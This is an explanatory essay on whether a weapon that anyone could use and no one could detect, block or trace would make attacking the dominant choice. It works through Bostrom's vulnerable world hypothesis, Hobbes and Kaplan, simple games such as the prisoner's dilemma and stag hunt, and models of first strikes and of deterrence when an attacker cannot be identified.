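# Would a destructive capability that anyone could use and no one could stop make attack the dominant choice, and what could prevent it?

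## The question and the terms needed to answer it

There is no weapon of mass destruction that almost anyone could obtain and nobody could stop or trace, but philosophers and strategists use hypothetical cases like this to ask how far peace depends on attack being difficult. If killing on a vast scale became easy, and safe for the killer, would each actor (a state, a group or a single person) do best to attack, whatever the others did? If so, could anything prevent them from attacking?

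The best-known version is an alternative history of the atomic bomb in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). In reality, the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and later work showed that a bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to produce. Bostrom supposes that physics had turned out differently and anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery, a case he calls "easy nukes".

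In Bostrom's scenario, Szilard would have tried to keep the secret. But to persuade other physicists to stop publishing, he would have had to tell them why, and any of them might have talked. If the American government had then closed the physics departments, the idle physicists would have wondered why, and some would have worked it out. Scientists abroad would have discovered the secret anyway. Bostrom thinks confiscating the ingredients would also fail, because no civilisation can give up metal, broken glass lies around for decades, and some people would hide their batteries before the police came. He expects that nihilists, extortionists and people who were merely curious would destroy many cities, while governments raided homes and executed people on the spot for owning the wrong materials.

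That is his optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody is left who can assemble a bomb. The danger returns as soon as people relearn how to make sheet glass and generate electric current.

This story proves nothing by itself. Its force comes mostly from the assumption that if very many people could destroy a city, some would, which is hard to dispute. Bostrom concludes that we were lucky because nuclear bombs turned out to be hard to make. Only nine states have them, and as far as anyone knows, no private group has ever had one.

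### Four properties

The easy nukes scenario is mainly about access. A harder case adds three assumptions. *The capability* is the hypothetical weapon in that harder case. It is available (many actors can get it), undetectable (nobody can learn that someone is preparing to use it), unblockable (no defence stops it once someone uses it), and unattributable (nobody can establish afterwards who carried out the attack).

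People tend to run these together, but each can occur without the rest.

- **Available.** In easy nukes the ingredients lie in every home, yet Bostrom thinks that a state using present-day surveillance to the full could catch the bomb-makers in many scenarios of this kind.
- **Undetectable.** An enemy cannot find a missile submarine at sea, so it cannot watch the crew get ready to fire. Only a few states can build such boats, though, and everyone knows which.
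- **Unblockable.** Bostrom allows that no adequate protection against nuclear weapons may ever be possible. They are scarce all the same.
- **Unattributable.** A taster can catch poison before the host eats it. If the taster misses it, any of a dozen people in the house may be the murderer.

Each of the four properties undermines safeguards in a different way. Police and inspectors depend on detection, shields and interceptors on blocking, and retaliation on attribution. Availability increases the number of actors that all these safeguards have to cover. A real technology with only three of the properties would therefore be a much milder problem than the capability, so the first thing to ask about any supposed example is which property it lacks.

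### Unusual motives and ordinary ones

Bostrom's general hypothesis is that at some level of technology the devastation of civilisation becomes extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The semi-anarchic default condition is roughly the world as it is, and it has three features. First, states cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make seriously illegal acts virtually impossible. Second, no reliable mechanism solves coordination problems between states when their vital security is at stake. Third, motives vary. Many actors pursue money, power or comfort, while a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed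 them.

Within that world he distinguishes several ways for a technology to bring ruin, and two of them matter a great deal for the capability.

In a *Type-1 vulnerability*, mass destruction becomes so easy that the apocalyptic residual is enough to cause the disaster. Easy nukes is the model case. How easy an attack must be depends on how much damage it does. If five semi-skilled people had to work for a year to make one small, bulky bomb, Bostrom thinks that most cities would probably survive. If those five people could instead make a disease able to kill billions in that time, civilisation would probably fall within a few years, because a single success anywhere would be enough.

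In a *Type-2a vulnerability*, powerful actors are able to devastate civilisation and have what they consider good reasons to do so. Bostrom's example is a Cold War in which neither superpower could protect its missiles from a surprise attack, so whichever fired first would come through fairly well and the other would be destroyed. Fear could then lead even a normal government to attack.

(His typology has two further classes. In Type-2b a great many people each do a little harm that adds up to catastrophe, as with a much worse version of global warming. In Type-0 a technology carries a hidden risk and destroys its inventors by accident.)

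Whether attack is the best choice for everyone is a question about Type-2a, since it concerns what sensible actors with ordinary aims would do. Even if the answer is no, the Type-1 danger remains, because restraint could be the best policy for all but a tiny fraction of those who hold the capability, and that fraction could still ruin the world. If there are only a handful of holders, the apocalyptic residual may well be absent, and incentives are then the whole problem. A capability that anyone could use and no one could stop is worse than either of Bostrom's model cases because it combines them. He pictures the actors of Type-2a as states, perhaps only two of them, but here anyone who chose to acquire the means would face the superpowers' dilemma.

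### Kaplan's veto and Hobbes's equality

The idea predates Bostrom. In *System and Process in International Politics* (1957), the political scientist Morton Kaplan described six possible international systems. In one, the "unit veto system", any actor, however small and weak, can destroy any other before being destroyed itself. The economist Kenneth Boulding, who reviewed the book in *Theoretical systems and political realities* (1958), thought this system was inspired by the prospect of the smallest nations having hydrogen bombs. He remarked that no such system had ever existed among states, but that the Colt revolver, the "equalizer", seemed to have produced something like it among people in the Wild West. The closest market equivalent he could find was one in which any firm can take all of a rival's customers by cutting its price slightly.

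Three centuries earlier, Thomas Hobbes had built a theory of government on the same kind of equality in *Leviathan* (1651). People differ in strength, he wrote, but "the weakest has strength enough to kill the strongest", whether by "secret machination" or by joining forces with others. He argued that because everyone is in danger from everyone else, people distrust one another, and the most reasonable way for them to protect themselves is to strike first. Hobbes thought that kings were in the same position towards each other, but that this caused less misery because their forts and armies also protected their subjects' work.

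In *Hobbes and the International Anarchy*, Hedley Bull (1981) connected Hobbes with the unit veto system. He pointed out that states used to be much safer than individuals. A person sleeps, falls ill and can die of one blow, while a state can post guards day and night and can often recover even from defeat. States were also unequally exposed, since an island power had less to fear than Belgium. If each state could instantly destroy every other, states would lose that relative safety and the inequality between them would disappear, leaving governments in the position of Hobbes's individuals. Yet Bull saw no rush towards world government as nuclear weapons spread. Instead, the new vulnerability was widely seen as a guarantee of peace, because fear of death was thought to immobilise the nuclear powers.

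That guarantee works only through retaliation, which requires knowing who attacked. In Kaplan's unit veto system, an actor can destroy its enemy first but can still be destroyed in return, because the victim's surviving forces or allies know whom to hit. In Boulding's Wild West, a man who drew his Colt in a saloon likewise did it in front of witnesses. The capability considered here lets an attacker stay unidentified. In that respect, Hobbes came closer to describing it in 1651, when he wrote of secret machinations, than Kaplan did with the hydrogen bomb in mind.

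### Three small games

Kaplan (1961) later warned readers, in *Problems of Theory Building and Theory Confirmation in International Politics*, not to treat his systems as descriptions of the world. He wrote that such models leave out most of what shapes real events and yield conclusions only under conditions that the theorist has to state. The same warning applies to the games below, which are useful because they require a precise definition of "attack is the best choice."

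A strategy is *dominant* for an actor if it gives that actor a better result than any alternative, whatever the others do. Suppose two actors, A and B, each choose once between restraint and a strike. Attack is dominant for A only if A would do better by striking than by restraining itself, both when B restrains itself and when B strikes.

Nothing guarantees that. In the table below restraint is dominant. (The numbers in all three tables are invented, a higher number is a better result, and A's result stands first.)

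| | B restrains | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 2, 3 |
| **A strikes** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |

A does better by choosing restraint in either column, getting 4 instead of 3 and 2 instead of 0, and the same is true for B. Payoffs like these would fit a weapon that also harms its user and doesn't protect against the other side's attack.

The *prisoner's dilemma* takes its name from a story about two arrested robbers. Each gets a lighter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, so both confess, and both end up worse off than if both had kept silent. In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), the results rank T > R > P > S. T is the temptation of defecting alone, R the reward for mutual cooperation, P the punishment for mutual defection, and S the "sucker" result of cooperating alone. With strikes in place of confessions:

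| | B restrains | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A strikes** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

Striking is now dominant for both players, so each gets 2 when both could have had 3. A can tell that striking is best from A's own results, without guessing what B intends. So if the players meet only once and the results have this order, assurances that B is peaceful give A no reason to hold back.

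Swapping the two highest results, so that joint restraint ranks above a successful surprise attack, turns the game into a *stag hunt*. In the fable, which goes back to a passage in Rousseau, two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can leave and catch a hare alone.

| | B restrains | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A strikes** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Neither choice is dominant here, because A does best by doing whatever B does. Joint restraint and joint attack are both equilibria, meaning that neither actor gains by changing course alone. A's better choice therefore depends on what A expects B to do. If B restrains with probability *p*, restraint is worth 4*p* to A, and a strike is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Restraint is better only when *p* is above two thirds. An actor who plans for the worst case will strike in any stag hunt, because the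 worst result comes from being the only one to hold back. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy correctly objects that such planning suits games in which the other side wants you to lose, whereas in a stag hunt a rational partner may be happy to see you do well.

Availability makes the stag hunt much harder. Suppose A faces many others, and a single striker among them is enough to put A in the right-hand column. Each of the others restrains with 99 per cent probability, independently of the rest. Once there are 41 of them, the chance that they all restrain falls below two thirds, and on these numbers A should strike, even though each of them is almost certain to restrain.

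The four properties of the capability do not determine which of the three games it would create. Robert Jervis, in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978), argued that states in a prisoner's dilemma are more likely to cooperate when being exploited does them little harm and exploiting others gains them little, when mutual cooperation benefits them greatly and its breakdown harms them greatly, and when each expects the other to cooperate. With this capability, being exploited might mean annihilation, which discourages cooperation, but a general exchange of attacks would be a catastrophe for all, which ought to favour restraint. The four properties imply that an attacker would risk very little, but they do not determine what he would gain.

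### What counts as defection

Game theorists call the uncooperative choice "defection". For this capability, the word can refer to three different acts, and an argument about one does not necessarily apply to the others.

*Acquiring* the capability is one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses the philosopher Philip Pettit's example of a lone holdout from disarmament. Everyone would be better off if all disarmed, but a single actor who secretly kept its weapons could subjugate the rest and leave them worse off than if nobody had disarmed. Nobody could detect a holdout who kept this capability. Some actors might also acquire it with no plan to use it, simply because others may have it. It is doubtful that this would make them safer, since a secret weapon deters nobody until its owner reveals it.

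The tables above describe *striking*, whose outcomes can rank differently from those of acquiring the capability. It is quite possible that hardly anyone would gain by attacking but nearly everyone would still prefer to hold the capability just in case. The world would then fill up with armed actors who all intend to restrain themselves. The calculation with the 41 neighbours gives some idea of how long that might last.

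*Declining to punish* is easier to overlook. Hobbes wrote that "covenants, without the sword, are but words", so someone has to enforce them. But punishing an attacker is expensive and dangerous, and each government would rather leave it to another. When the same players meet repeatedly, punishment can in principle keep them cooperating, because each can respond to what the other did last time. This requires knowing what the other did, and Kenneth Oye's *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (1985) includes the ability to tell cooperation from defection among the factors that decide whether states cooperate. After an attack with the capability, governments cannot tell who defected, so one that did not want to retaliate could always say truthfully that it did not know whom to hit.

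## When striking first pays

The three games above used invented payoffs, and different numbers would have changed the answers. Whether attack is dominant depends on how a successful strike compares with peace, and on how joining a war compares with waiting to be attacked.

The economists Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2008), in *Defensive Weapons and Defensive Alliances*, give a simple model of both comparisons. Two countries repeatedly choose between peace and attack. As long as both stay peaceful, each receives π. A country that strikes an unprepared opponent receives f, and its victim receives s. If both attack at once, each receives w. The model assumes a first-strike advantage, f > w > s, so attacking alone beats a war that both sides start, and that in turn beats waiting for the blow. With an invented number for each letter, A's results are:

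| | B restrains | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | π = 10 | s = 0 |
| **A strikes** | f = 8 | w = 2 |

If B strikes, A gets w by striking too and s by holding back, and w is larger by assumption. If B holds back, A gets f by striking and π by holding back. So striking is dominant if and only if f is greater than π. If π is greater than f, as in the table, the game is a stag hunt.

The fact that no one can stop an attack therefore does not by itself make attacking the dominant choice, because the attacker may still be better off at peace. For example, a pedestrian cannot stop a driver who decides to swerve onto the pavement, but hardly any driver has anything to gain by doing so.

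The assumption that w exceeds s is also doubtful here. It holds for bombers parked on an airfield, because the country that strikes first destroys some of the bombers that would have attacked it. But if nobody can detect the capability, A does not know where B keeps it, and A's strike may kill a great many people without preventing B's. In that case w is no greater than s, and an actor who prefers peace to victory has no reason to strike, however frightened it is, because striking would not protect it.

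(In the full model the choice recurs, and the value of a strike includes the war that follows it. A strike that pays in the short run may not pay once the victim has hit back. The letters below stand for such totals.)

### What a successful strike is worth

Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, break the value of victory into parts. Two states each have an income of 1 a year and spend *a* of it on arms. They quarrel over something worth γ, which they split equally in peacetime. The winner of a war takes all of γ, rules the loser's territory (worth λ to it) and needs no more arms, because it has no rival left. The war costs it *c* a year from then on. Next year counts only δ times as much as this year. Peace is then better than an attack that is certain to succeed if

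*c* > γ/2 + δ(λ + *a*).

They call this the Pyrrhic victory condition. It is the right test for an unblockable weapon because such a weapon makes the chance of success 100 per cent. If γ is 0.4, λ is 0.3, *a* is 0.1 and δ is 0.9, the right-hand side is 0.56, so a sure victory pays unless it costs the winner more than 56 per cent of its original income every year. If the attacker doesn't want the territory, the figure falls to 29 per cent.

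Most of these gains look smaller when the attacker uses the capability. A strike that flattens cities leaves less to conquer. The attacker would also usually have to choose between taking territory and staying anonymous, because occupying troops would reveal who sent them.

An attacker gains most from removing a rival when it has only one. In the model, the winner can then stop buying arms because nobody is left to fear. If almost anyone can obtain the capability, someone else may be just as dangerous next year, so the winner has to keep buying arms.

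An attacker might gain from extortion without striking. Baliga and Sjöström (2019), in *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, model two players who can each seize part of a disputed territory and dare the other to fight. The more a war would harm the victim, the more it gives up to avoid one, so a weapon of mass destruction should support very large demands. But a demand tends to point to whoever would benefit from it, so extortionists lose some anonymity.

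Fear of a future attack lowers the value of peace without changing the prize for attacking. Korhonen (2013) recalls in *MAD with aliens?* that in 1954 a study group of the American Joint Chiefs of Staff briefed President Eisenhower on a plan to deliberately bring on a war with the Soviet Union before it had enough thermonuclear weapons to threaten the United States. The argument was that if war has some chance of breaking out each year, it will come eventually, and later wars will be worse. At a risk of 2 per cent a year, the chance of 35 years of peace is slightly less than half. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that the yearly risk never falls. Eisenhower's government didn't start the war, and the Soviet Union later collapsed without one.

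An attack can also harm the attacker. Korhonen points out that even very unequal partners can gain from trade, and an attacker that destroys its partner loses that gain. Fallout and nuclear winter could also harm a nuclear attacker even if its victim never fired back. Most thinking about war treats reprisal as the greatest harm an attacker risks, and anonymity threatens to remove that risk. How much trade and fallout would still matter depends on the attacker and the weapon. A government whose people live by exports has much more to lose than a small sect, and a weapon that harmed only its target would cause no fallout.

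It therefore seems unlikely that f would exceed π for everyone. Most actors have no quarrel with most others and gain nothing from their deaths. But some bitter rivals would probably prefer a safe victory to continued peace, and for them attacking would be the dominant choice.

### How much fear it takes

An actor who prefers peace may still attack out of fear. Let *q* be the chance, as A sees it, that B will strike. With the numbers in the table, restraint is worth 10(1 − *q*) to A, and a strike is worth 8(1 − *q*) + 2*q*. The two are equal when *q* is 0.5. If A thinks an attack more likely than that, striking is the better choice. In general the threshold is

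*q*\* = (π − f) / [(π − f) + (w − s)].

The economist Thomas Schelling (1980) gives an equivalent rule in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. He compares the loss from attacking by mistake, π − f, with the loss from failing to attack by mistake, w − s. Both are 2 here, which gives the even odds.

Daniel Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, called this kind of threshold the "critical risk". He assumed that a strike lands before the opponent can act, so the result is the same whatever the opponent was planning. The threshold then becomes (π − f)/(π − s), which is only 20 per cent in the example. People are much quicker to strike when doing so reliably forestalls the other side's attack.

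Ellsberg used the idea to criticise proposals for putting unprotected, slow-reacting American missiles in Europe. A well-planned Soviet attack could destroy them on the ground, so they would add little to American retaliation. But they would make an American first strike more damaging. The Soviet Union would then lose more by waiting, so a weaker suspicion of an American attack could lead it to strike first. He preferred weapons that survive a first strike, such as missiles on submarines. An undetectable capability resembles a submarine only in that nobody can be confident of destroying it first.

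The threshold also shows that Bressler and colleagues are wrong to conclude that attack is never the best response when the Pyrrhic victory condition holds. If war reduces the winner's payoff by 0.6 a year and the other figures are as above, lasting peace is worth 11 in total and a certain victory 10.6, so a state has no reason to attack a neighbour it knows will stay peaceful. If both attack, each has an even chance of winning, which is worth 5.75. The victim of a one-sided attack gets only 0.9. By their own payoffs, then, a state should attack out of fear once it thinks its neighbour is more than 7.6 per cent likely to attack.

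Having more actors can make this fear much worse. Suppose A has the payoffs in the table and faces 100 other actors, each of which independently has a probability *p* of attacking and could ruin A with one strike. If A could remove all 100 threats with one strike, the 50 per cent threshold would apply to the chance that at least one of them attacks. The chance that none attacks is (1 − *p*)^100, which falls below a half when *p* passes 0.69 per cent. A could therefore be more than 99 per cent sure that each of the others would hold back and still do better by attacking them all.

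The earlier calculation with 41 neighbours relied on the same assumption, that A's strike helps against whoever attacks. It is a strong one. Suppose instead that A's strike removes one rival and leaves 99 others, any of whom can still ruin A. The chance that those 99 all hold back, (1 − *p*)^99, is the same whether A strikes or not:

- Restraint is worth (1 − *p*)^99 × 10(1 − *p*).
- A strike is worth (1 − *p*)^99 × [8(1 − *p*) + 2*p*].

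The common factor cancels, so the choice reduces to the two-player game. A should strike only if it thinks that particular rival is more than 50 per cent likely to attack. When *p* is 0.69 per cent, restraint is worth 5 and striking one rival is worth only 4. Even 4 overstates the value of striking, because the other 99 would then know that somebody had started killing and might become more dangerous.

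A could try to hit all hundred, but f would then be the value of living in a world where nearly everyone else is dead. If that value is 4 instead of 8, the chance of attack from each of the others at which striking first pays rises from 0.69 to about 1.4 per cent, which is still very low. A large number of possible attackers is therefore most dangerous when one of them can strike all the others at once.

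### Why more weapons can help or hurt

So far, A's belief about B has been an assumption. *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2008) derives the fear of attack from its model. If both sides know exactly what peace is worth, a peaceful equilibrium exists whenever a surprise attack is no better than peace. The payoffs w and s don't affect this, because nobody expects an attack in that equilibrium.

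Then they blur the picture slightly. Each side gets its own estimate of π, close to the truth but not identical to the other's. On a very bad estimate, attack pays whatever the other side does. An actor with a slightly better estimate has to allow that the other's may be worse, so it attacks as a precaution. That gives an actor with a still better estimate a reason to attack, and so on. The chain stops only where restraint remains the better bet even though the other side is as likely to attack as not. For two similar actors, peace therefore requires

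π > f + w − s.

This remains true even when the estimates become almost perfect. In the table, π and f + w − s are both 10, so peace is exactly at the threshold of collapse, even though both sides prefer it to a successful attack.

The model gives a surprising answer on weapons. Larger arsenals make war worse for everybody, so they reduce f, which favours peace. But they may reduce s even faster, and then it becomes more urgent not to be the victim. Some invented numbers show both effects:

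| | f | w | s | π needed if both sides know the payoffs | π needed if their estimates differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Few weapons** | 8 | 2 | 0 | 8 | 10 |
| **More weapons** | 7 | 1 | −5 | 7 | 13 |
| **Enough to ruin both sides** | −8 | −9 | −10 | −8 | −7 |

Chassang and Padró i Miquel suggest that this could explain why people credit nuclear weapons with preventing a direct clash in the Cold War but blame semi-automatic rifles for fueling civil wars in Africa. The paper does not test this interpretation against data on actual wars. Its result for very destructive weapons also depends on the assumption that it hardly matters who fires first when arsenals are huge.

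The capability may break that assumption. It is as destructive as the weapons in the bottom row, but an attacker whom nobody can identify might escape the ruin. In that case, s would fall as far as it does with nuclear weapons while f would stay high, which is closer to the middle row. If a strike also gave some protection, the capability would affect peace as a rifle does.

In this model, unequal strength can make a first strike less likely. A much stronger side has little to fear, and a much weaker one gains little by striking first, so neither is in a hurry to attack. The weaker side still needs enough arms to make conquest unattractive. A capability available to everyone would remove this stabilizing inequality, as Bull expected the unit veto system to do.

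Chassang and Padró i Miquel find that a missile defence reassures its owner but also protects it from retaliation if it attacks first. Among patient players, the added temptation to attack usually outweighs the reassurance, so the lack of any defence has some benefit. A defensive alliance works better, because allies can help the victim of an unprovoked attack without helping an aggressor. But if they don't know who attacked first, the alliance has the same drawbacks as a missile defence.

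### False alarms and spirals of fear

In Schelling's example of the problem, a householder goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer that the burglar just leave. But each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to shoot. Schelling asked whether such fears would reinforce each other even between perfectly rational people.

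In his first model they don't. He gave joint restraint a value of 1, a successful surprise attack 0.5, a simultaneous attack 0 and being attacked by surprise −0.5. Each player also had some chance, known to both, of attacking by mistake or through madness. When both chances were 20 per cent, both players held back. When one was 80 per cent and the other 20 per cent, the player with the lower chance attacked in self-defence, and the other, expecting this, attacked as well. Fear never raised the chance of war by degrees, because the original risks were either too small to change either player's choice or large enough to make war certain.

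Schelling found a gradual spiral when he added imperfect warning systems to his model. A radar operator may miss a real bomber, or mistake a seagull for one and start a war, and reducing one error increases the other. When a government thinks an attack is more likely, it sensibly responds on less evidence, which makes it more likely to attack by accident. Its opponent sees this and does the same. Both end up worse off, and if each is equally likely to attack on purpose, both would prefer to have no warning systems.

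An undetectable weapon would enforce that bargain. It gives no sign of its approach, so nobody could mistake a seagull for it and start a war over a false alarm. But the bargain only works if a successful surprise attack is worth less to the attacker than peace. Otherwise, the chance of being caught helps deter the attack, and an undetectable weapon would remove that chance.

Schelling's other remedies would be harder to use. He recommended that players visibly weaken their own ability to achieve surprise, or pay to improve the other side's alarms. He compared this to two distrustful partners who each keep a padlock on their shared vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy him one. But an actor with an undetectable capability can't show anyone that it has locked the capability away. The players also wouldn't know each other's chances of attacking, which Schelling's first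 model assumes they do, so Chassang and Padró i Miquel's model, in which players have only blurred estimates, is the better guide.

### Fear or failed deterrence

Some conflicts start without fear. In Baliga and Sjöström's territorial game, a player who seizes land is committed to fight unless the other gives way, so they fight if both seize land. Sometimes each player becomes more aggressive when it expects aggression from the other, as in a stag hunt. At other times each becomes more aggressive when it expects the other to back down, as in chicken, where two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. In that case, war results because the players fear each other too little to give way.

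Their model resembles a stag hunt when the losses from fighting are fairly small and moving first brings a large advantage, and chicken otherwise. For two equal players, with the whole territory valued at 1, greater losses from fighting make conflict more likely until those losses and the first mover's extra chance of winning add up to one half. Up to that point, greater losses mainly let a challenger demand more. Beyond it, the victim would already surrender everything, so further increases only make challengers more careful.

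A war fought with this capability would be extremely costly, which makes the game chicken in Baliga and Sjöström's model, where players can always avoid a fight by conceding. They note in a footnote that if players instead feared surprise attacks that led straight to war, high costs together with a large first-mover advantage could produce a stag hunt. So the same capability could create a game of chicken when someone threatens to use it, and a stag hunt when someone fears a strike without warning.

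The difference matters because frightened actors need reassurance, while an extortionist who expects surrender must be met with firmness, and the two remedies conflict. In earlier work, the same economists found that extremists can set off a war with provocative messages when fear drives the conflict, but not when the players are in a game of chicken. In chicken, pacifists can prevent a war by persuading one side to back down.

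Baliga and Sjöström also show why taking a little land at a time may not benefit a player. A player who loses land has more reason to fight for it later. In a two-round example, players who care only about the present each have a 20 per cent chance of seizing land in the first round, which gives a 4 per cent chance of war in that round. Players who care equally about both rounds don't seize any land in the first. This deterrent doesn't apply to an attacker who can wipe out its rival, because the rival can't fight to regain the land.

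### Could an overwhelming offence be better than a moderate one?

Bressler and colleagues argue that as attack becomes easier, states' welfare falls and then partly recovers. States are best off when defence is very strong, because they can keep the peace with few weapons. As attack gets easier, they have to spend more to deter each other, and eventually they fight. If attack becomes easier still, they do somewhat better, because wars are shorter and preparing for them takes less of their income.

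In the model, an attacker with arms A facing a defender with arms D wins with probability *m*A/(*m*A + D), where *m* measures the advantage of attack. If the two have equal arms, the attacker wins half the time when *m* is 1, three quarters of the time when it is 3 and nine tenths of the time when it is 9. When the result depends more on who attacks, an extra weapon changes it less, so states at war buy fewer weapons. They buy the most when attack and defence are evenly matched.

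The historical examples are about unification. In China's Warring States period, better siege technology and military organisation helped Qin Shi Huang conquer the whole country in nine years and end centuries of fighting. Bressler and colleagues interpret their result cautiously, noting that many governments have expected a quick victory and got years of slaughter, and that states do better to unite by agreement than by conquest.

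The model offers little reassurance about a world with the capability. Its gains come from wars that do little damage and end the conflict for good. A war of mass destruction is unlikely to do so little damage, and it wouldn't end the conflict, because the winner could not stop its new subjects from obtaining the same weapon. The model also has only two states, so the winner has no rivals left, whereas in a world with many actors it would still face all the others after each victory.

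### Attack between the stars

The debate about whether humanity should try to contact extraterrestrials provides an unusually clean test of this reasoning. Some writers suggest that the galaxy is silent because civilisations destroy each other on sight, or hide for fear of being destroyed. Korhonen asked whether such an attack would be rational.

The weapons would be almost impossible to block. A one-tonne probe travelling at half the speed of light carries the energy of 3.3 billion tonnes of TNT, about half that of the world's nuclear stockpile, and at present nobody could reliably find and stop it in time. Peaceful intentions would be almost impossible to verify. Even so, Korhonen thinks a preventive strike would be a bad gamble. A civilisation too advanced to be hurt gains no security by attacking. One that can be hurt has to worry about survivors, since 5,000 people growing at 1 per cent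 a year could become seven billion again in about 1,400 years. (Korhonen gives a little over 700 years, which would take growth of 2 per cent.) Unknown third parties might also see the attack and decide to destroy the attacker as a threat.

Korhonen reduces this to four conditions. The attacker must have identified the right targets, hit them hard enough and permanently destroyed the victim's ability to retaliate, and there must be no third party able and willing to punish the attacker. If the attacker is 95 per cent sure of each condition, the chance that at least one fails and brings punishment is 1 − 0.95⁴, or 18.5 per cent. If it is 90 per cent sure of each, the chance is 34 per cent. Korhonen suggests that an expected loss of 1 to 10 per cent of everything the attacker has might be enough to deter it, judging by what people have thought sufficient for nuclear powers.

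His calculation leaves out the danger of waiting. A frightened civilisation might think doing nothing is riskier than an 18.5 per cent chance of ruin. In the example with π = 10, suppose that punishment reduces the attacker's result from 8 to 0. The value of a surprise strike falls to about 6.5, and between two actors the perceived chance of being attacked that would justify striking first rises from 50 to 64 per cent. Punishment on this scale helps much less when there are a hundred potential enemies and one strike would remove them all, because the threshold rises only from 0.69 to about 1 per cent for each enemy.

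The fear could also grow quickly. *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* (2025) considers travellers moving so close to the speed of light that, as they approach, they would see all of human civilisation unfold in less than a year. For them, a harmless species could become dangerous almost at once, which gives them a strong motive to hide or strike early.

In Korhonen's case, additional actors can deter an attack because they might punish the attacker, whereas in the game with 101 actors each one was another possible attacker and so another reason to strike. Suppose there are a hundred third parties, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of being able and willing to punish an attack. Even if the attacker is 95 per cent sure of each of the other three conditions, its risk of punishment rises to 69 per cent. But this protection requires the third parties to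 find out who attacked. If they can't, a larger population still contains more possible attackers, but punishment is no more likely.

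## Retaliation when the attacker is unknown

A calculating attacker weighs his gain against the expected penalty, which is the harm retaliation would do him multiplied by the chance that it hits him. If he values an attack at 5 and the harm from retaliation at 100, a 5 per cent chance that the victim finds him is enough to cancel the gain. A severe penalty can therefore deter him even when the victim is unlikely to find him.

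Punishing innocent actors weakens their reason not to attack, because deterrence depends on how much attacking raises an actor's risk of punishment. Suppose an actor would face a 30 per cent risk of retaliation if he attacked. If he would otherwise face no risk, attacking adds 30 percentage points, and he holds back. But if he has such a bad reputation that he already faces a 28 per cent risk of being punished for somebody else's attack, attacking adds only 2 points, and he goes ahead.

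### One defender and many suspects

In *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (2020), Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky model this problem with cyberattacks in mind. Their model has one defender and *n* possible attackers.

1. At most one attacker gets an opportunity. He knows what an attack would be worth to him and decides whether to go ahead.
2. The defender sees a signal, meaning all the evidence it has, such as which servers the attack came from and how the attacker wrote the code. The signal may also be that nothing unusual has happened.
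3. The defender decides whether to retaliate, and against whom. Retaliation costs its target 1. Hitting the guilty party is worth *y* to the defender, and hitting an innocent one is worth *y* − 1, which is a loss because *y* is less than 1.

A defender who thinks a suspect is guilty with probability β gains by retaliating if β is greater than 1 − *y*. If *y* is a quarter, it has to be more than 75 per cent sure. An attacker *i*, for his part, attacks if his gain is greater than

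Σ (πᵢˢ − π₀ˢ) rᵢˢ.

Here πᵢˢ is the chance that an attack by attacker *i* produces signal *s*, π₀ˢ is the chance of the same signal when nobody has attacked, and rᵢˢ is the chance that the defender retaliates against *i* after seeing it. The sum over all signals measures how much attacking raises *i*'s risk of retaliation.

The defender can make three kinds of mistake, and Baliga and colleagues give a real case of each. One is a false alarm. In 2018 the Democratic National Committee told the FBI that Russian hackers seemed to be trying to get into its voter database, but the Michigan Democratic Party had hired the hackers to simulate a Russian attack.

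A country can also fail to notice that it has been attacked. The Stuxnet worm made centrifuges at Iran's Natanz nuclear plant malfunction for more than a year, while the Iranians blamed faulty parts, incompetent engineers or saboteurs at home. European researchers eventually discovered the worm because it was infecting computers worldwide.

The defender can also blame the wrong actor. In 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible military action against Iraq, intruders working through Abu Dhabi took sensitive data from American military networks. Investigators in the case, called Solar Sunrise, first blamed Iraq, and the United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi. The intruders were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

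The most important result is that when one suspect becomes more aggressive, the others do too. Suppose A, B and C each attack 10 per cent of the time when they get the chance, and the evidence shows only that one of them did it. Each is then guilty with probability one third. If A starts attacking 80 per cent of the time, the probability that A is guilty rises to 80 per cent, and the probability for B and C falls to 10 per cent each, although their behaviour has not changed. The defender now retaliates against A and leaves B and C alone, so they attack more as well.

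This suggests that an actor whom no punishment can deter does harm beyond his own attacks, because people whom punishment would otherwise have stopped can attack knowing that he may be blamed.

The process does not escalate indefinitely. Suspicion depends on how suspects compare, so if everyone attacks twice as often, each remains at least as suspect as before. Baliga and colleagues prove that their model has only one equilibrium. In some models of crime, by contrast, offenders overwhelm the police, and a town can settle at either a low or a high crime rate.

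Attackers can also plant evidence that points to someone else. According to American officials, Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses to attack the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics. Russian hackers have used Iranian tools to break into organisations in the Middle East. In the model, an impostor prefers to imitate actors who are aggressive and whose own attacks are easy to detect and identify, because a defender readily believes evidence against such actors.

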